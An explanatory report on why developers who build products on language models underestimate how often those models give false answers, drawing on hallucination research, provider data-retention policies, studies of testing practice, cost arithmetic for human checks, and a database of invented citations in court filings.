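# How application developers misjudge the limitations of AI models, and how model providers could detect it

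## Model providers, application developers and the people who use their products

Companies build many products on other companies' language models, and some of those products fail because the developer misjudged what the model could reliably do. In April 2025, customers of Cursor, a coding assistant from the startup Anysphere, asked why the software kept logging them out. They got an email from "Sam" attributing the logouts to a new login policy. Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that Sam was a bot and Anysphere had no such policy.

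Four parties are involved in a failure of this kind. The model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, makes the language model, the program that produces the text, and offers it to others. The application developer builds a product on that model, the deployer makes the product available to people, and the end user types into it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists Anysphere as both developer and deployer of the bot. It lists the maker of the underlying model as "unknown".

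The developer and the deployer are often separate companies. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a help page about its strongest models, mentions products built on its model Claude that have their own business customers. A bank might buy an assistant of this kind and offer it to its account holders, though somebody else chose the model inside it.

The EU's AI Act gives "provider" and "deployer" specific legal meanings. Under Article 3, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal and non-professional purposes. So a firm that sells a support chatbot under its own brand can legally be the chatbot's provider even though it rents the model from OpenAI, which is the model's provider.

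### One request from start to finish

Suppose a furniture shop buys a support assistant from a software company, which built it on a model from a large provider. A customer asks the assistant whether they can return a sofa bought in the sale.

The model receives much more than that question. The assistant's software first assembles one long text, which begins with the system prompt. This contains the developer's standing instructions, which the customer normally never sees. They tell the model to answer as the shop's support agent, be friendly and keep it short. Many products then add a retrieval step, in which software searches the shop's documents and pastes the most relevant passages into the text. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Foundry service, describes the same sequence for its own customers. The service fetches data from the source the customer has connected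 and adds it to the prompt, and the model processes the enlarged prompt.

The search usually looks for passages that resemble the question. In the small retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system that Fasolino (2026) built for *In RAG We Trust?*, software turns the question and every stored passage into lists of 384 numbers, compares the lists, and gives the model the three closest passages. This kind of closeness measures whether a passage is about the same thing as the question, not whether it contains the answer.

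The model then takes the whole text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), as Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. A separate rule picks one token, the software adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Some products run filters before and after this process. The assistant's software can then show the answer to the customer at once or pass it to a member of staff to read first. In the example, the shop decides which.

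Lin also stresses that the model's weights, the numbers set in training, do not change during use. So the model does not learn the shop's rules from last week's customers. If no passage about sale returns is in the text, the model can answer only from whatever it absorbed in training about how shops generally handle them.

### Why a fluent answer can be false

A model's false answer may still read perfectly well. A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

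Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. In the first stage a model learns the patterns of a very large body of text. Spelling has patterns, so models rarely misspell. Birthdays have none: nothing about a name makes 15 June likelier than 3 October, and any date has the right form. To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues compare producing statements with an easier job, that of sorting them into valid and invalid. The test set for the sorting job is half true statements and half random errors, and any language model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible erroneous statements. They then prove that

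error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate at sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio |V|/|E| is tiny. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of its training text, and they argue that ordinary training makes it small. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its δ would be large, since people do not write like that. Where facts follow no pattern, sorting valid statements from errors goes wrong up to half the time, and the bound on errors approaches one. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

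That bound applies to the model after the first stage of training. Providers then train it further, partly to reduce such errors. According to the second half of the argument, errors survive because most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one in ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model that always guesses outscores an equally knowledgeable one that admits doubt. Providers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore reward them for guessing when they don't know the answer.

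*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations besides this one. Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs. Training on human ratings also adds a bias, because raters prefer answers that agree with them. This is a problem for a support bot, whose customers mostly hope for a yes. The proof is the least useful of these explanations to a developer, because it covers every possible input and doesn't show how often a model goes wrong on the few hundred kinds of question that a furniture shop gets. However, there is evidence that larger models are reasonably good at rating their own confidence on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. A developer can try to use those ratings, but they don't appear in an ordinary prose answer.

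### What retrieval and instructions change

Retrieval addresses the problem directly by giving the model the missing fact, and this can greatly improve accuracy. Lin cites an early test on FreshQA, a set of factual questions, in which retrieval improved the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 32.6 to 49.0 percent relative to the same model without it.

The way the model writes stays the same, though, and Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis also covers systems with search and retrieval. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the errors that remain, in which a date, a figure or a causal link appears in the answer but not in the document, and nothing in the writing marks it as unsupported. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the common causes. The passages may be on the right topic but lack the answer, as would happen if the shop's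 returns page covered only full-price goods. Documents may contradict each other, as an old policy and its replacement do. The fact may also be in the middle of a long text, where models make poorer use of it. The survey also cites an older test of legal research tools that used retrieval and still hallucinated at rates of up to 33 percent, contrary to their vendors' claims. In agents, which are systems that carry out many steps in a row, a false statement from one step can also enter the text for the next.

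The instructions a developer gives a model affect its answers as much as the documents do. Fasolino instructed Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to answer only from the supplied passages and otherwise reply "Not enough information". When given three true but unrelated passages, it gave that reply in all 147 runs. With no passages and an instruction to use its own knowledge, the same model answered 83.7 percent of the same questions correctly and never declined. With normal retrieval, the score was lower, at 77.6 percent, because some searches missed the relevant passages. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model answered the San Francisco 49ers without retrieval and "Not enough information" with it.

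These runs used one small model and 37 distinct questions, and they differed in their documents as well as their instructions, so they only illustrate the point. A current frontier model might behave quite differently in either setting. But a developer could conclude from the first setup that the model never makes things up, or from the second that it knows plenty, and either conclusion would describe the setup rather than the model. Lin advises tying any statement about what a model can do to a particular arrangement of prompt, tools and settings. A developer who tries a model in the provider's own chat app and then ships it with a different system prompt has not tested the product.

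### How the model reaches the developer

A developer can get a model from its provider, from a cloud company, or as a file to download. This choice largely determines whether the provider ever receives the text of a request.

Developers can reach a model directly through the provider's API, an interface through which one company's software sends requests to another's. By default, OpenAI logs prompts and answers from its API for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse. Under zero data retention it keeps neither, but a customer needs OpenAI's approval and becomes responsible for its own users' compliance with OpenAI's policies. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says the company deletes API customers' data within 30 days, but stores conversations for up to two years if its safety software flags them. But its developer documentation, *API and data retention*, says the company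 keeps no conversation content by default, except for 30 days with what it calls Covered Models, its strongest, which are the Fable and Mythos models released since June 2026.

According to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic's staff cannot by default read the text the company retains. A small group of approved reviewers gets access only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. Newer arrangements restrict providers' access further. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that looks for patterns across related requests while the text stays in storage that the customer controls, or under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI learns an alert's category and severity but sees none of the content. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar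 scheme, due to arrive in phases from autumn 2026, in which the flags go straight to the customer. Both companies designed these systems to catch serious misuse, which does not include errors such as a made-up returns policy.

When developers use a model through a cloud platform, the model's provider may not see any of the prompts or answers. Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from several providers, and AWS's *Data retention* states that Bedrock does not currently share customers' content with them. For the Fable models, Amazon keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. For most OpenAI models, Amazon keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. The same page makes customers responsible for their inputs and outputs. Microsoft also tells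 customers of its OpenAI service that their prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI.

Amazon's customers can also buy Claude through a second service, Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic handles the data there, as it does for Claude in Microsoft Foundry, so two firms with Amazon accounts and the same Claude model can differ in whether Anthropic holds any of their text.

Developers who download a model's weights can run it without sending requests to the provider. Fasolino's whole experiment, for example, ran on one computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. Developers may also be running something other than what the provider tested. Lin gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose official app uses filters on the company's servers to interrupt answers on politically sensitive topics. The downloaded weights come without those filters. Some of the censorship is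 in the weights themselves, but outside groups have retrained or edited them to remove much of it.

### Who can see what

A provider is best placed when developers access its model directly and it retains the data. Even then, the record of a request holds the system prompt, any retrieved passages, the conversation so far and the answer, but lacks much else. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied 998,481 actions that Claude had requested through the public API. It had no reliable way to join separate requests into one session, and it could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered went through, or tell real use from tests.

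Human review is the hardest thing for a model provider to see. Anthropic had Claude judge from the text of each request whether a person was involved, and Claude found one in 73 percent of actions. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes found a person where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figure as an upper bound. It also warns that an agent that looks fully autonomous "may have human review downstream that we cannot observe". A provider could therefore wrongly conclude that someone at the furniture shop reads the answers before they go out, or that no one does.

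The provider also lacks the facts that would show an answer to be false. "You have thirty days to return a sale item" may be true of one shop and false of another, and only someone who knows the shop's rule can tell. The provider has that rule only if retrieval included it in the request.

The application developer knows its own system prompt, its documents and what it promised its customers. It also hears complaints, or at least those the deployer passes on, but it does not see how the same model failed in other companies' products. End users have the least information, because they see only their own question and the answer. In Cursor's case, the email was not even labeled as written by a bot.

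| Party | System prompt and retrieved passages | Question and answer | Whether a person checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider, direct access, text kept | Yes, for a limited time and mostly through software | Yes, on the same terms | No; it can only guess from the text |
| Model provider, direct access, zero retention | Only by software, while the request runs | Only by software, while the request runs | No |
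| Model provider, Amazon Bedrock or OpenAI models in Microsoft Foundry | No | No | No |
| Model provider, downloaded weights | No | No | No |
| Cloud company | Where it keeps the text | Where it keeps the text | No |
| Application developer | Yes | Yes, if its product keeps records | Only if it is also the deployer |
| Deployer | Depends on what the developer discloses | Usually | Yes |
| End user | No | Yes, their own | No |

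## What misjudging a model's limitations means, and why developers do it

A developer misjudges a model's limitations when they believe its errors are rarer than they are and therefore leave out a safeguard that would have been worth adding. Every language model gets some answers wrong, so errors in a product don't necessarily mean that its developer misjudged the model.

Four quantities make this exact. A safeguard costs C for each answer, and an error that reaches a user costs L. The developer believes that a share q of the answers are wrong, while the true share is p. Without the safeguard, errors cost qL per answer by the developer's estimate and pL in fact. The misjudgment matters when

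qL < C < pL

or, dividing by L, when the ratio C/L lies between the believed rate and the true one. If both rates fall on the same side of C/L, the developer has the wrong number but still makes the right decision.

Suppose it costs the furniture shop $2 to have an employee check one of the assistant's answers, and a wrong answer costs $200 in refunds and lost business. Checking saves money if more than 1 percent of the answers are wrong. The developer tries 50 questions, finds no wrong answers, concludes that errors are too rare to worry about, and ships without checks. If the true error rate is 3 percent, errors cost an average of $6 per answer. At 10,000 answers a month, the shop saves $20,000 on checks but loses $60,000 to errors.

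The test of 50 questions was unlikely to reveal this. If a share p of all answers is wrong, the chance of 50 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^50.

| True error rate | Loss per unchecked answer | Chance that 50 test answers are all correct | Chance that 300 are all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1 | 78% | 22% |
| 1% | $2 | 61% | 5% |
| 2% | $4 | 36% | 0.2% |
| 3% | $6 | 22% | 0.01% |
| 6% | $12 | 5% | Below 0.01% |

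If the true error rate is 3 percent, more than one developer in five would see no errors in a test of 50 answers. At the usual 95 percent confidence, 50 correct answers rule out only error rates above roughly 6 percent, and it takes about 300 to rule out rates above 1 percent. A developer with no prior idea of the rate could use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary wrong answer and one imaginary right answer to the tally. That gives an estimate of 1/52, or 1.9 percent, which is high enough to make the check worthwhile.

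The calculation also assumes that the developer recognises wrong answers. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged model-written statements about what a piece of code guarantees once it has run. They were right about 74 percent of the correct statements but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Answers about sofa returns are probably easier to judge than code. But if the shop's developer also caught only about half of the wrong answers, a test of 50 answers would show no errors 48 percent of the time at a true error rate of 3 percent. A reviewer who caught half of the errors would also save only half as much, so the $2 check would pay for itself only above an error rate of about 2 percent.

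Developers can also overestimate a model's limitations and pay for checks they don't need, or drop a product that would have worked. That wastes money but doesn't leave users without a safeguard, so it falls outside the definition.

### What does not count as misjudgment

A useful test is whether the developer would have acted differently had it known the true error rate.

A model error is a single false answer, and it doesn't by itself show that the developer misjudged the model. The developer may have known how often such errors occur and had good reason not to check for them. A developer can also misjudge a model for months before the first serious error. Cursor's support bot made a model error when it emailed a user about a login policy it had invented. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, also misjudged the model if it thought such inventions were too rare to be worth checking for, but not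 if it had measured their rate and accepted it. The email alone isn't enough to tell which was the case.

End users can also trust a model too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions about cases alone and with a model's help, which raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But they resisted incorrect advice 92 percent of the time when it had no supporting citation and 35 percent of the time when it had one. A developer who knows this can still reasonably release the tool, because the physicians did better with it overall. But the developer misjudges the tool if it assumes that the physicians will catch the model's errors. In that case p should be the rate of errors that get past the user, and the developer's q is too low because it overestimates how often users catch errors.

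When a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents and files them without checking, this is over-reliance, because the lawyer is an end user who has put no product in front of anyone. The inequality still seems to hold, since looking up a case takes minutes and citing one that doesn't exist can bring sanctions. The distinction matters in practice because the company that runs the chatbot is often the model provider itself, so there may be no separate application developer to warn. If a law firm buys a research assistant and gives it to its associates with no rule about checking, the firm is a deployer and the misjudgment is the firm's.

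Deliberate misuse is easier to distinguish from misjudgment. Someone who uses a model to write fake product reviews may know its error rate very well, and better information about its limitations would only help them do it.

A team that knowingly releases a faulty product is harder to classify. *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 practitioners about how they test products built on language models. One, a data scientist, said that when testers report a fault late in development, the team releases the product and says it will deal with the fault later. If such a team knows how often the fault occurs, it has not misjudged the fault, and the release may even be profitable, because other people bear part of the cost of an error. Suppose the furniture shop bears $40 of the $200 and its customers bear $160. The shop's own break-even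 rate is then 5 percent. At a true rate of 3 percent, it saves $0.80 on every unchecked answer, while its customers lose $4.80. Telling the shop the true rate would not change its decision, but making it pay the full $200 would. A team that has seen a few bad answers and guesses that they are rare, however, may still be underestimating how often the fault occurs.

The furniture shop might also have asked the right question and received a false answer. Suppose the software company that sold it the assistant promised that the product never invents anything, as some vendors of legal research tools have done. If the shop believes this and leaves out a check as a result, it has misjudged the model, because the definition depends on what the shop believes, even when much of the blame belongs to the seller. If the seller knew how often the assistant invents things, it misled its customer but did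 not misjudge the model. One product can therefore have a well-informed developer and a deployer that misjudges the model, and a model provider that could see only the developer's side would miss the problem.

### Six mistaken beliefs

When developers underestimate a model's error rate, the cause is often a general belief about how models work. Six such beliefs are common, and each is partly true. Lin pairs every misconception in his catalogue with the fact it grew out of, which is a good way to treat these six too.

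Some developers believe that the model knows its sources, so they ask it to name one for each answer and treat the reply as a record of where the answer came from. Without retrieval, no such record exists, and the model generates a book title or case name the same way it generates any other text. The belief is widespread among users. Lin cites a study in which users confused generating text with searching for it, and *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post about a survey of the public, calls this the "database lookup" misconception. In that survey, only 49 percent of AI users knew about hallucinations, compared with 52 percent of non-users. Developers are presumably better informed than the public, though people can now build a product on a model without programming.

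Other developers treat an instruction as a guarantee. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024), a study of product teams at Microsoft, quotes an engineer who counted three guardrails on a product: the model's own training, an instruction not to answer legal or medical questions, and a filter on the input and output text. According to the study, only the filter is a real guardrail. No separate program enforces an instruction. Still, developers can have good reasons to rely on one. One of the five practitioners interviewed for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) had written guardrails into the system prompt because filters made the product too slow. That may be sensible if a developer has measured how often the model breaks the instruction.

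Developers who believe that retrieval stops a model from making things up are at least half right. A human-resources assistant given the leave policy will usually report it correctly and only occasionally add a condition that the policy doesn't contain. But retrieval usually comes with links to sources, and a citation made the physicians much worse at resisting bad advice. A developer who adds retrieval and citations may therefore reduce the number of errors while making users less likely to catch those that remain.

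Many teams expect benchmark scores to carry over to their own task. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with eight people who built or studied systems based on language models. Several had checked whether benchmark scores predicted which model worked best for their purpose, and they found no correlation. One start-up founder had instead printed a thousand outputs and read them all. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical, in which 86 percent had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its scores suggested. The group was small and self-selected, and a feeling is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the interviews.

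*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) helps explain why benchmark scores transfer badly. A model's reliability depends on its role in a system, the input it gets and the form of its output. GPT-4 produced valid initial plans for 40 of 100 problems in Blocksworld, a set of block-stacking puzzles, but that score doesn't show how often it would judge somebody else's plans correctly. Other components can also hide the model's failures. If software repairs bad plans, the product's success rate will exceed the model's, so a developer who wants the model's own rate has to record each output before other components process it. Benchmarks still have a use, and several practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed consult public rankings when they first choose a model.

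Developers also tend to assume that a model behaves the same in a long conversation as in a short one. A tutoring app may pass tests on five-answer chats, but students may then use it for an hour and get sixty answers. Even if the model stays equally good, with an error rate of 1 percent per answer, the chance of at least one error rises from 5 percent over five answers to 45 percent over sixty, if errors are independent. The model may also get worse, because the text it works from keeps growing and includes its own earlier mistakes. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper on uneven AI performance, lists context length, phrasing and formatting among the things that can make a model fail where it would otherwise succeed, in ways that are hard to predict.

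The last belief is that a disclaimer is enough. A line under the chat window warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't reduce errors, and it helps only if readers respond by checking. About half of the users in the survey of the public did not know that models make things up, so the warning may mean little to them. In the experiment *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 participants did three tasks with GPT or Claude models after seeing a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page sometimes oversold or undersold the model that actually answered, and participants' ratings followed their expectations more than the model's performance. A warning might likewise lower people's opinion of a product without making them better at spotting its errors, although the experiment did not test warnings. The result also suggests how a developer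 could come to trust a model because of its place in the provider's range. Correct information elsewhere doesn't reliably protect the company either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline to what its chatbot had told a customer.

### How people generalise from a few answers

Even a developer who holds none of these beliefs has to guess how a model will do on questions nobody has tried. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make that guess. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

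For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds, so the researchers trained a small language model during the survey to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and showed those pairs more often. They collected 18,972 judgments, which were fairly predictable from the text of the questions. People seem to revise their beliefs more after a wrong answer than after a right one. The trained model estimated the average chance of a revision at 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one.

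The study then compared these beliefs with what eight models could do. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly calculated an economic quantity, which raised people's confidence that a model could do basic arithmetic, but then got an arithmetic problem wrong. It kept track of the players in one puzzle about a soccer team but failed on another that was almost identical. It correctly answered a question about Hume's view of morality but misjudged which of two people had done something clearly wrong.

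Vafa and colleagues scored the models by giving wrong answers a weight α relative to right ones. With that weight, a person should use a model only when its chance of being right is at least α/(1 + α). The same rule applies to the furniture shop. An unchecked right answer saves the shop $2 and an unchecked wrong one costs it $198 net, so α is 99 and the model must be right at least 99 percent of the time. When right and wrong answers had equal weight, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the eight models, with a score of 0.569. At the 99 percent threshold it came last, with 0.379, behind much smaller models.

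A more capable model can do worse than a weaker one when the stakes are high. Its additional right answers make people confident about questions on which it still fails, and the harm from those failures can outweigh the benefits. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The first can do nothing else, so its users learn to give it only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its users conclude that it is good at mathematics, give it single-variable problems too, and get more wrong answers than users of the first model.

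GPT-4's last place is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at the 99 percent threshold. It is more worrying that they all scored so low. Errors are weighted so heavily at this threshold that the score reflects almost entirely how much people doubted the model on questions it then got wrong. A score of 0.38 means that, on average, people gave the model about a 60 percent chance of being right on those questions. The results are also limited evidence about developers today, because the participants were members of the public who saw one answer at a time, while a developer sees many, and the models are now old.

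Later experiments support the mechanism, though they did not repeat the comparison between large and small models. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested whether people judge AI by what is hard for humans. In its laboratory experiments, people took failure on a task that humans find easy, or success on one that humans find hard, as strong evidence of a model's overall ability. This distorted their beliefs in predictable ways and could lead them to poor decisions about whether to use the model. For example, ChatGPT passed an MBA exam in operations management but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". A developer who saw only the exam result would expect too much of the model, and one who saw only the miscount would expect too little. A field experiment with an AI that gives parenting advice also found evidence that people judge AI this way.

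*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict the choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf. On average, their predictions were much closer to other people's choices than to the model's. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after they have seen evidence to the contrary. That expectation works well enough with human colleagues, since somebody who can define a metaphor can usually recognise one. Models often have one such ability without the other. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) uses an existing term, "potemkin understanding", for cases where a model passes one test of a concept but fails another that anyone who understood it would find easy. Current models fail in fewer places than GPT-4 did, but that doesn't make the remaining failures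 easier to foresee, and developers see more good answers that reassure them.

Asking a model how reliable it is doesn't solve the problem, because models tend to overestimate themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models were overconfident when predicting which tasks they could solve, and stayed overconfident while working through tasks with many steps. Showing them their past failures substantially reduced the overconfidence in some models, particularly Claude models, but did not remove it in any. Models also rate an answer more highly when it appears as their own than when it appears as a user's, by up to 19.5 percent on a set of mathematics problems in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). A developer who wants a model to double-check its answer can easily reduce this bias by presenting the answer as somebody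 else's.

### How product teams test

Good testing would correct a developer's wrong guess about a model's limitations, and several studies have looked at how teams test. Nahar and colleagues interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and then emailed a survey to 12,878 more. Fewer than 3 percent responded (332 people), and only 182 of the responses concerned work with language models. Of the respondents, 76.6 percent reported manual effort in testing, 46.5 percent chose their measures ad hoc, and 42.1 percent reported that test cases depended heavily on synthetic data, which teams often generated with language models. Van der Maden and colleagues cite this survey as showing that teams spend 76.6 percent of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3 percent have proper evaluation. But in the original, 76.6 percent is a share of respondents, and 36.3 percent appears beside the complaint that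 evaluation is lacking or inconsistent.

The interviews suggest a cause that the survey could not capture. Engineers bring habits from ordinary software, where the same input normally gives the same output and a test that passes today will pass tomorrow. One interviewee at Microsoft often met engineers who treated a benchmark like a set of such tests and wanted a 100 percent pass rate, even though 63 failures were useful information about the system's limits. Someone with that habit could easily read 50 error-free answers as 50 passed tests rather than a small sample from a process that varies. Another interviewee said that it is easy to get a feature running and much harder to know how good it is.

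Twelve of van der Maden and colleagues' 19 interviewees began testing with "vibe checks", trying the product and going by feel. Some teams tested only questions that they expected to go well, and one interviewee reported that some launched without any evaluation. Seventeen interviewees had trouble turning their results into improvements. One team measured how closely its chatbot's answers followed the source documents, but when an interviewee asked what the developers would do if the score was 0.5, nobody wanted to answer. A poor score could come from the prompt, the retrieval step, the model or the way they interact, and teams often couldn't tell which. A practitioner interviewed by Lee and Kahng spent two months adjusting prompts and saw accuracy rise, but at some point "just had to settle".

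Van der Maden and colleagues disagree that all this is bad practice. They see manual testing as a necessary adaptation, whereas they say Nahar and colleagues treat it as a burden that better tools should lift. A general-purpose model comes without a test set for any particular product. Many of the qualities that matter have no agreed right answer, and familiar measures often don't track what users experience. In one example, a woman who tried a chatbot called it patronising, a problem its makers hadn't noticed and no standard score would have revealed. Van der Maden and colleagues therefore propose helping teams make informal testing more systematic, for instance by writing down what a tester disliked and turning it into a criterion for next time.

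This argument is persuasive about tone and usefulness, and about finding out what to test for, but much less so about how often a product states something false. Whether a customer can return a sale sofa has a right answer, and a developer cannot tell an error rate of 1 percent from one of 3 percent by feel. That requires hundreds of answers, checked by somebody who knows the rule. One interviewee sensibly suggested that the effort put into evaluation should be proportional to the stakes. But a developer who underestimates the error rate will also underestimate the stakes, and so will test too little to discover the mistake.

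*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that many teams keep the safeguards that matter most. It studied agents that companies had deployed or were piloting, through 20 case studies and a survey covering 86 systems. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with expected answers, which looks like the same weakness. Yet 68 percent of the surveyed systems took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 74 percent relied on people to check the output, although only 31 respondents answered the question about checking. Several teams let their agents read data but not change it, or released them to their own employees first, where mistakes do less harm. Teams like these can be quite wrong about the error rate and still do little harm, because they have not used their estimate to justify removing the safeguards.

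These teams may not be typical. The sample came partly through professional networks and favours teams that got an agent working. The data are also from 2025, when agents were weaker and developers had less reason to take people out of the loop. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) points out that earlier interview studies of AI-based software predate agents. None of the studies of product teams asked developers to estimate an error rate and then measured it, so they show the conditions for misjudgment but not how common it is.

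Developers may be slow to correct a false belief about a model after launch, even though real use produces the hundreds of answers that their test lacked. Privacy rules kept Microsoft's teams from reading their commercial customers' conversations, and few users click the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that many teams depend on. Pan and colleagues describe an AI agent for insurance whose mistakes came to light only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. The error rate can also change after launch, since prompts that suit one version of a model may fail with the next. For this reason, one team in Pan and colleagues' study kept an older model running beside the newer one.

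## Invented citations in court filings

False answers are unusually easy to find in court filings, because opponents and judges can look up every decision that a brief cites. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database, reports that their brief cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the other side questioned these decisions, the lawyers handed in copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written and which cited more cases that did not exist.

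### How a model writes a case that does not exist

One of the invented decisions was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.* American case citations have a fixed form that gives the two parties, the volume and page of a series of law reports, the court and the year. Models have seen this form so often in training that they rarely get it wrong. The content follows patterns too. In a dispute with an airline, the defendant is probably an airline and the plaintiff has a surname. After the names, the model adds a court that hears such disputes and a year that suits them. The citation looks coherent because the model fitted each part to the parts before it, without looking anything up. Volume and page numbers are like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' example, since any number has the right form and no pattern leads to the true one.

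A model's accuracy also depends on how well its training text covered a case. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking a model without retrieval when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, a case the model has read about many times. The model may have read little or nothing about an obscure case, and it can produce a realistic year that is wrong.

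Lawyers also tend to ask for a case that supports their side, which assumes that one exists. Chat systems often accept a false premise in a question, a tendency that Magesh and colleagues call contrafactual bias. One of their test questions asked for a case establishing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels. A model that accepts the premise will supply a case.

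Quotations from real cases can be false for similar reasons. A model may have learned a decision's name and subject from summaries without learning its exact words, and it can put quotation marks around a sentence of its own. Retrieval helps, but a retrieved passage may contain a view that the court goes on to reject, because judges usually set out the parties' arguments and the lower court's ruling before they give their own. When Magesh and colleagues tested Westlaw's research tool, it produced an answer wrongly stating that a federal appeals court had found a statute unconstitutional. The defendant had argued this and the court had disagreed.

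The second kind of error takes much longer to catch because somebody has to read the cited opinion. A search exposes *Varghese* in a minute, but a real case cited for something it doesn't establish will pass a search in KeyCite, Westlaw's citation checker, as Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out. Such errors may now be common. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court as saying that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and false statements of law. Even lawyers who know about an error may not fix it properly. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case described in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), lawyers learned that their brief contained invented quotations and filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

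### What the database counts

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, and discussed the matter in more than a passing reference. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call. He leaves out mere allegations of invented material and does not try to track all fake citations or all use of AI in court.

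The database therefore misses every false citation that nobody noticed, and any that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about it. It also covers the United States better than other countries, because American court records are easier to get. Some entries record only a warning, not a punishment.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Earlier counts come from the database itself and from totals noted at the time by Willison (2025), TinyApps in *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

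| Date | Decisions listed | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| End of 2025 | About 712 | 2.7 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.4 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

The total can only go up, so the quarterly figures are more informative. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

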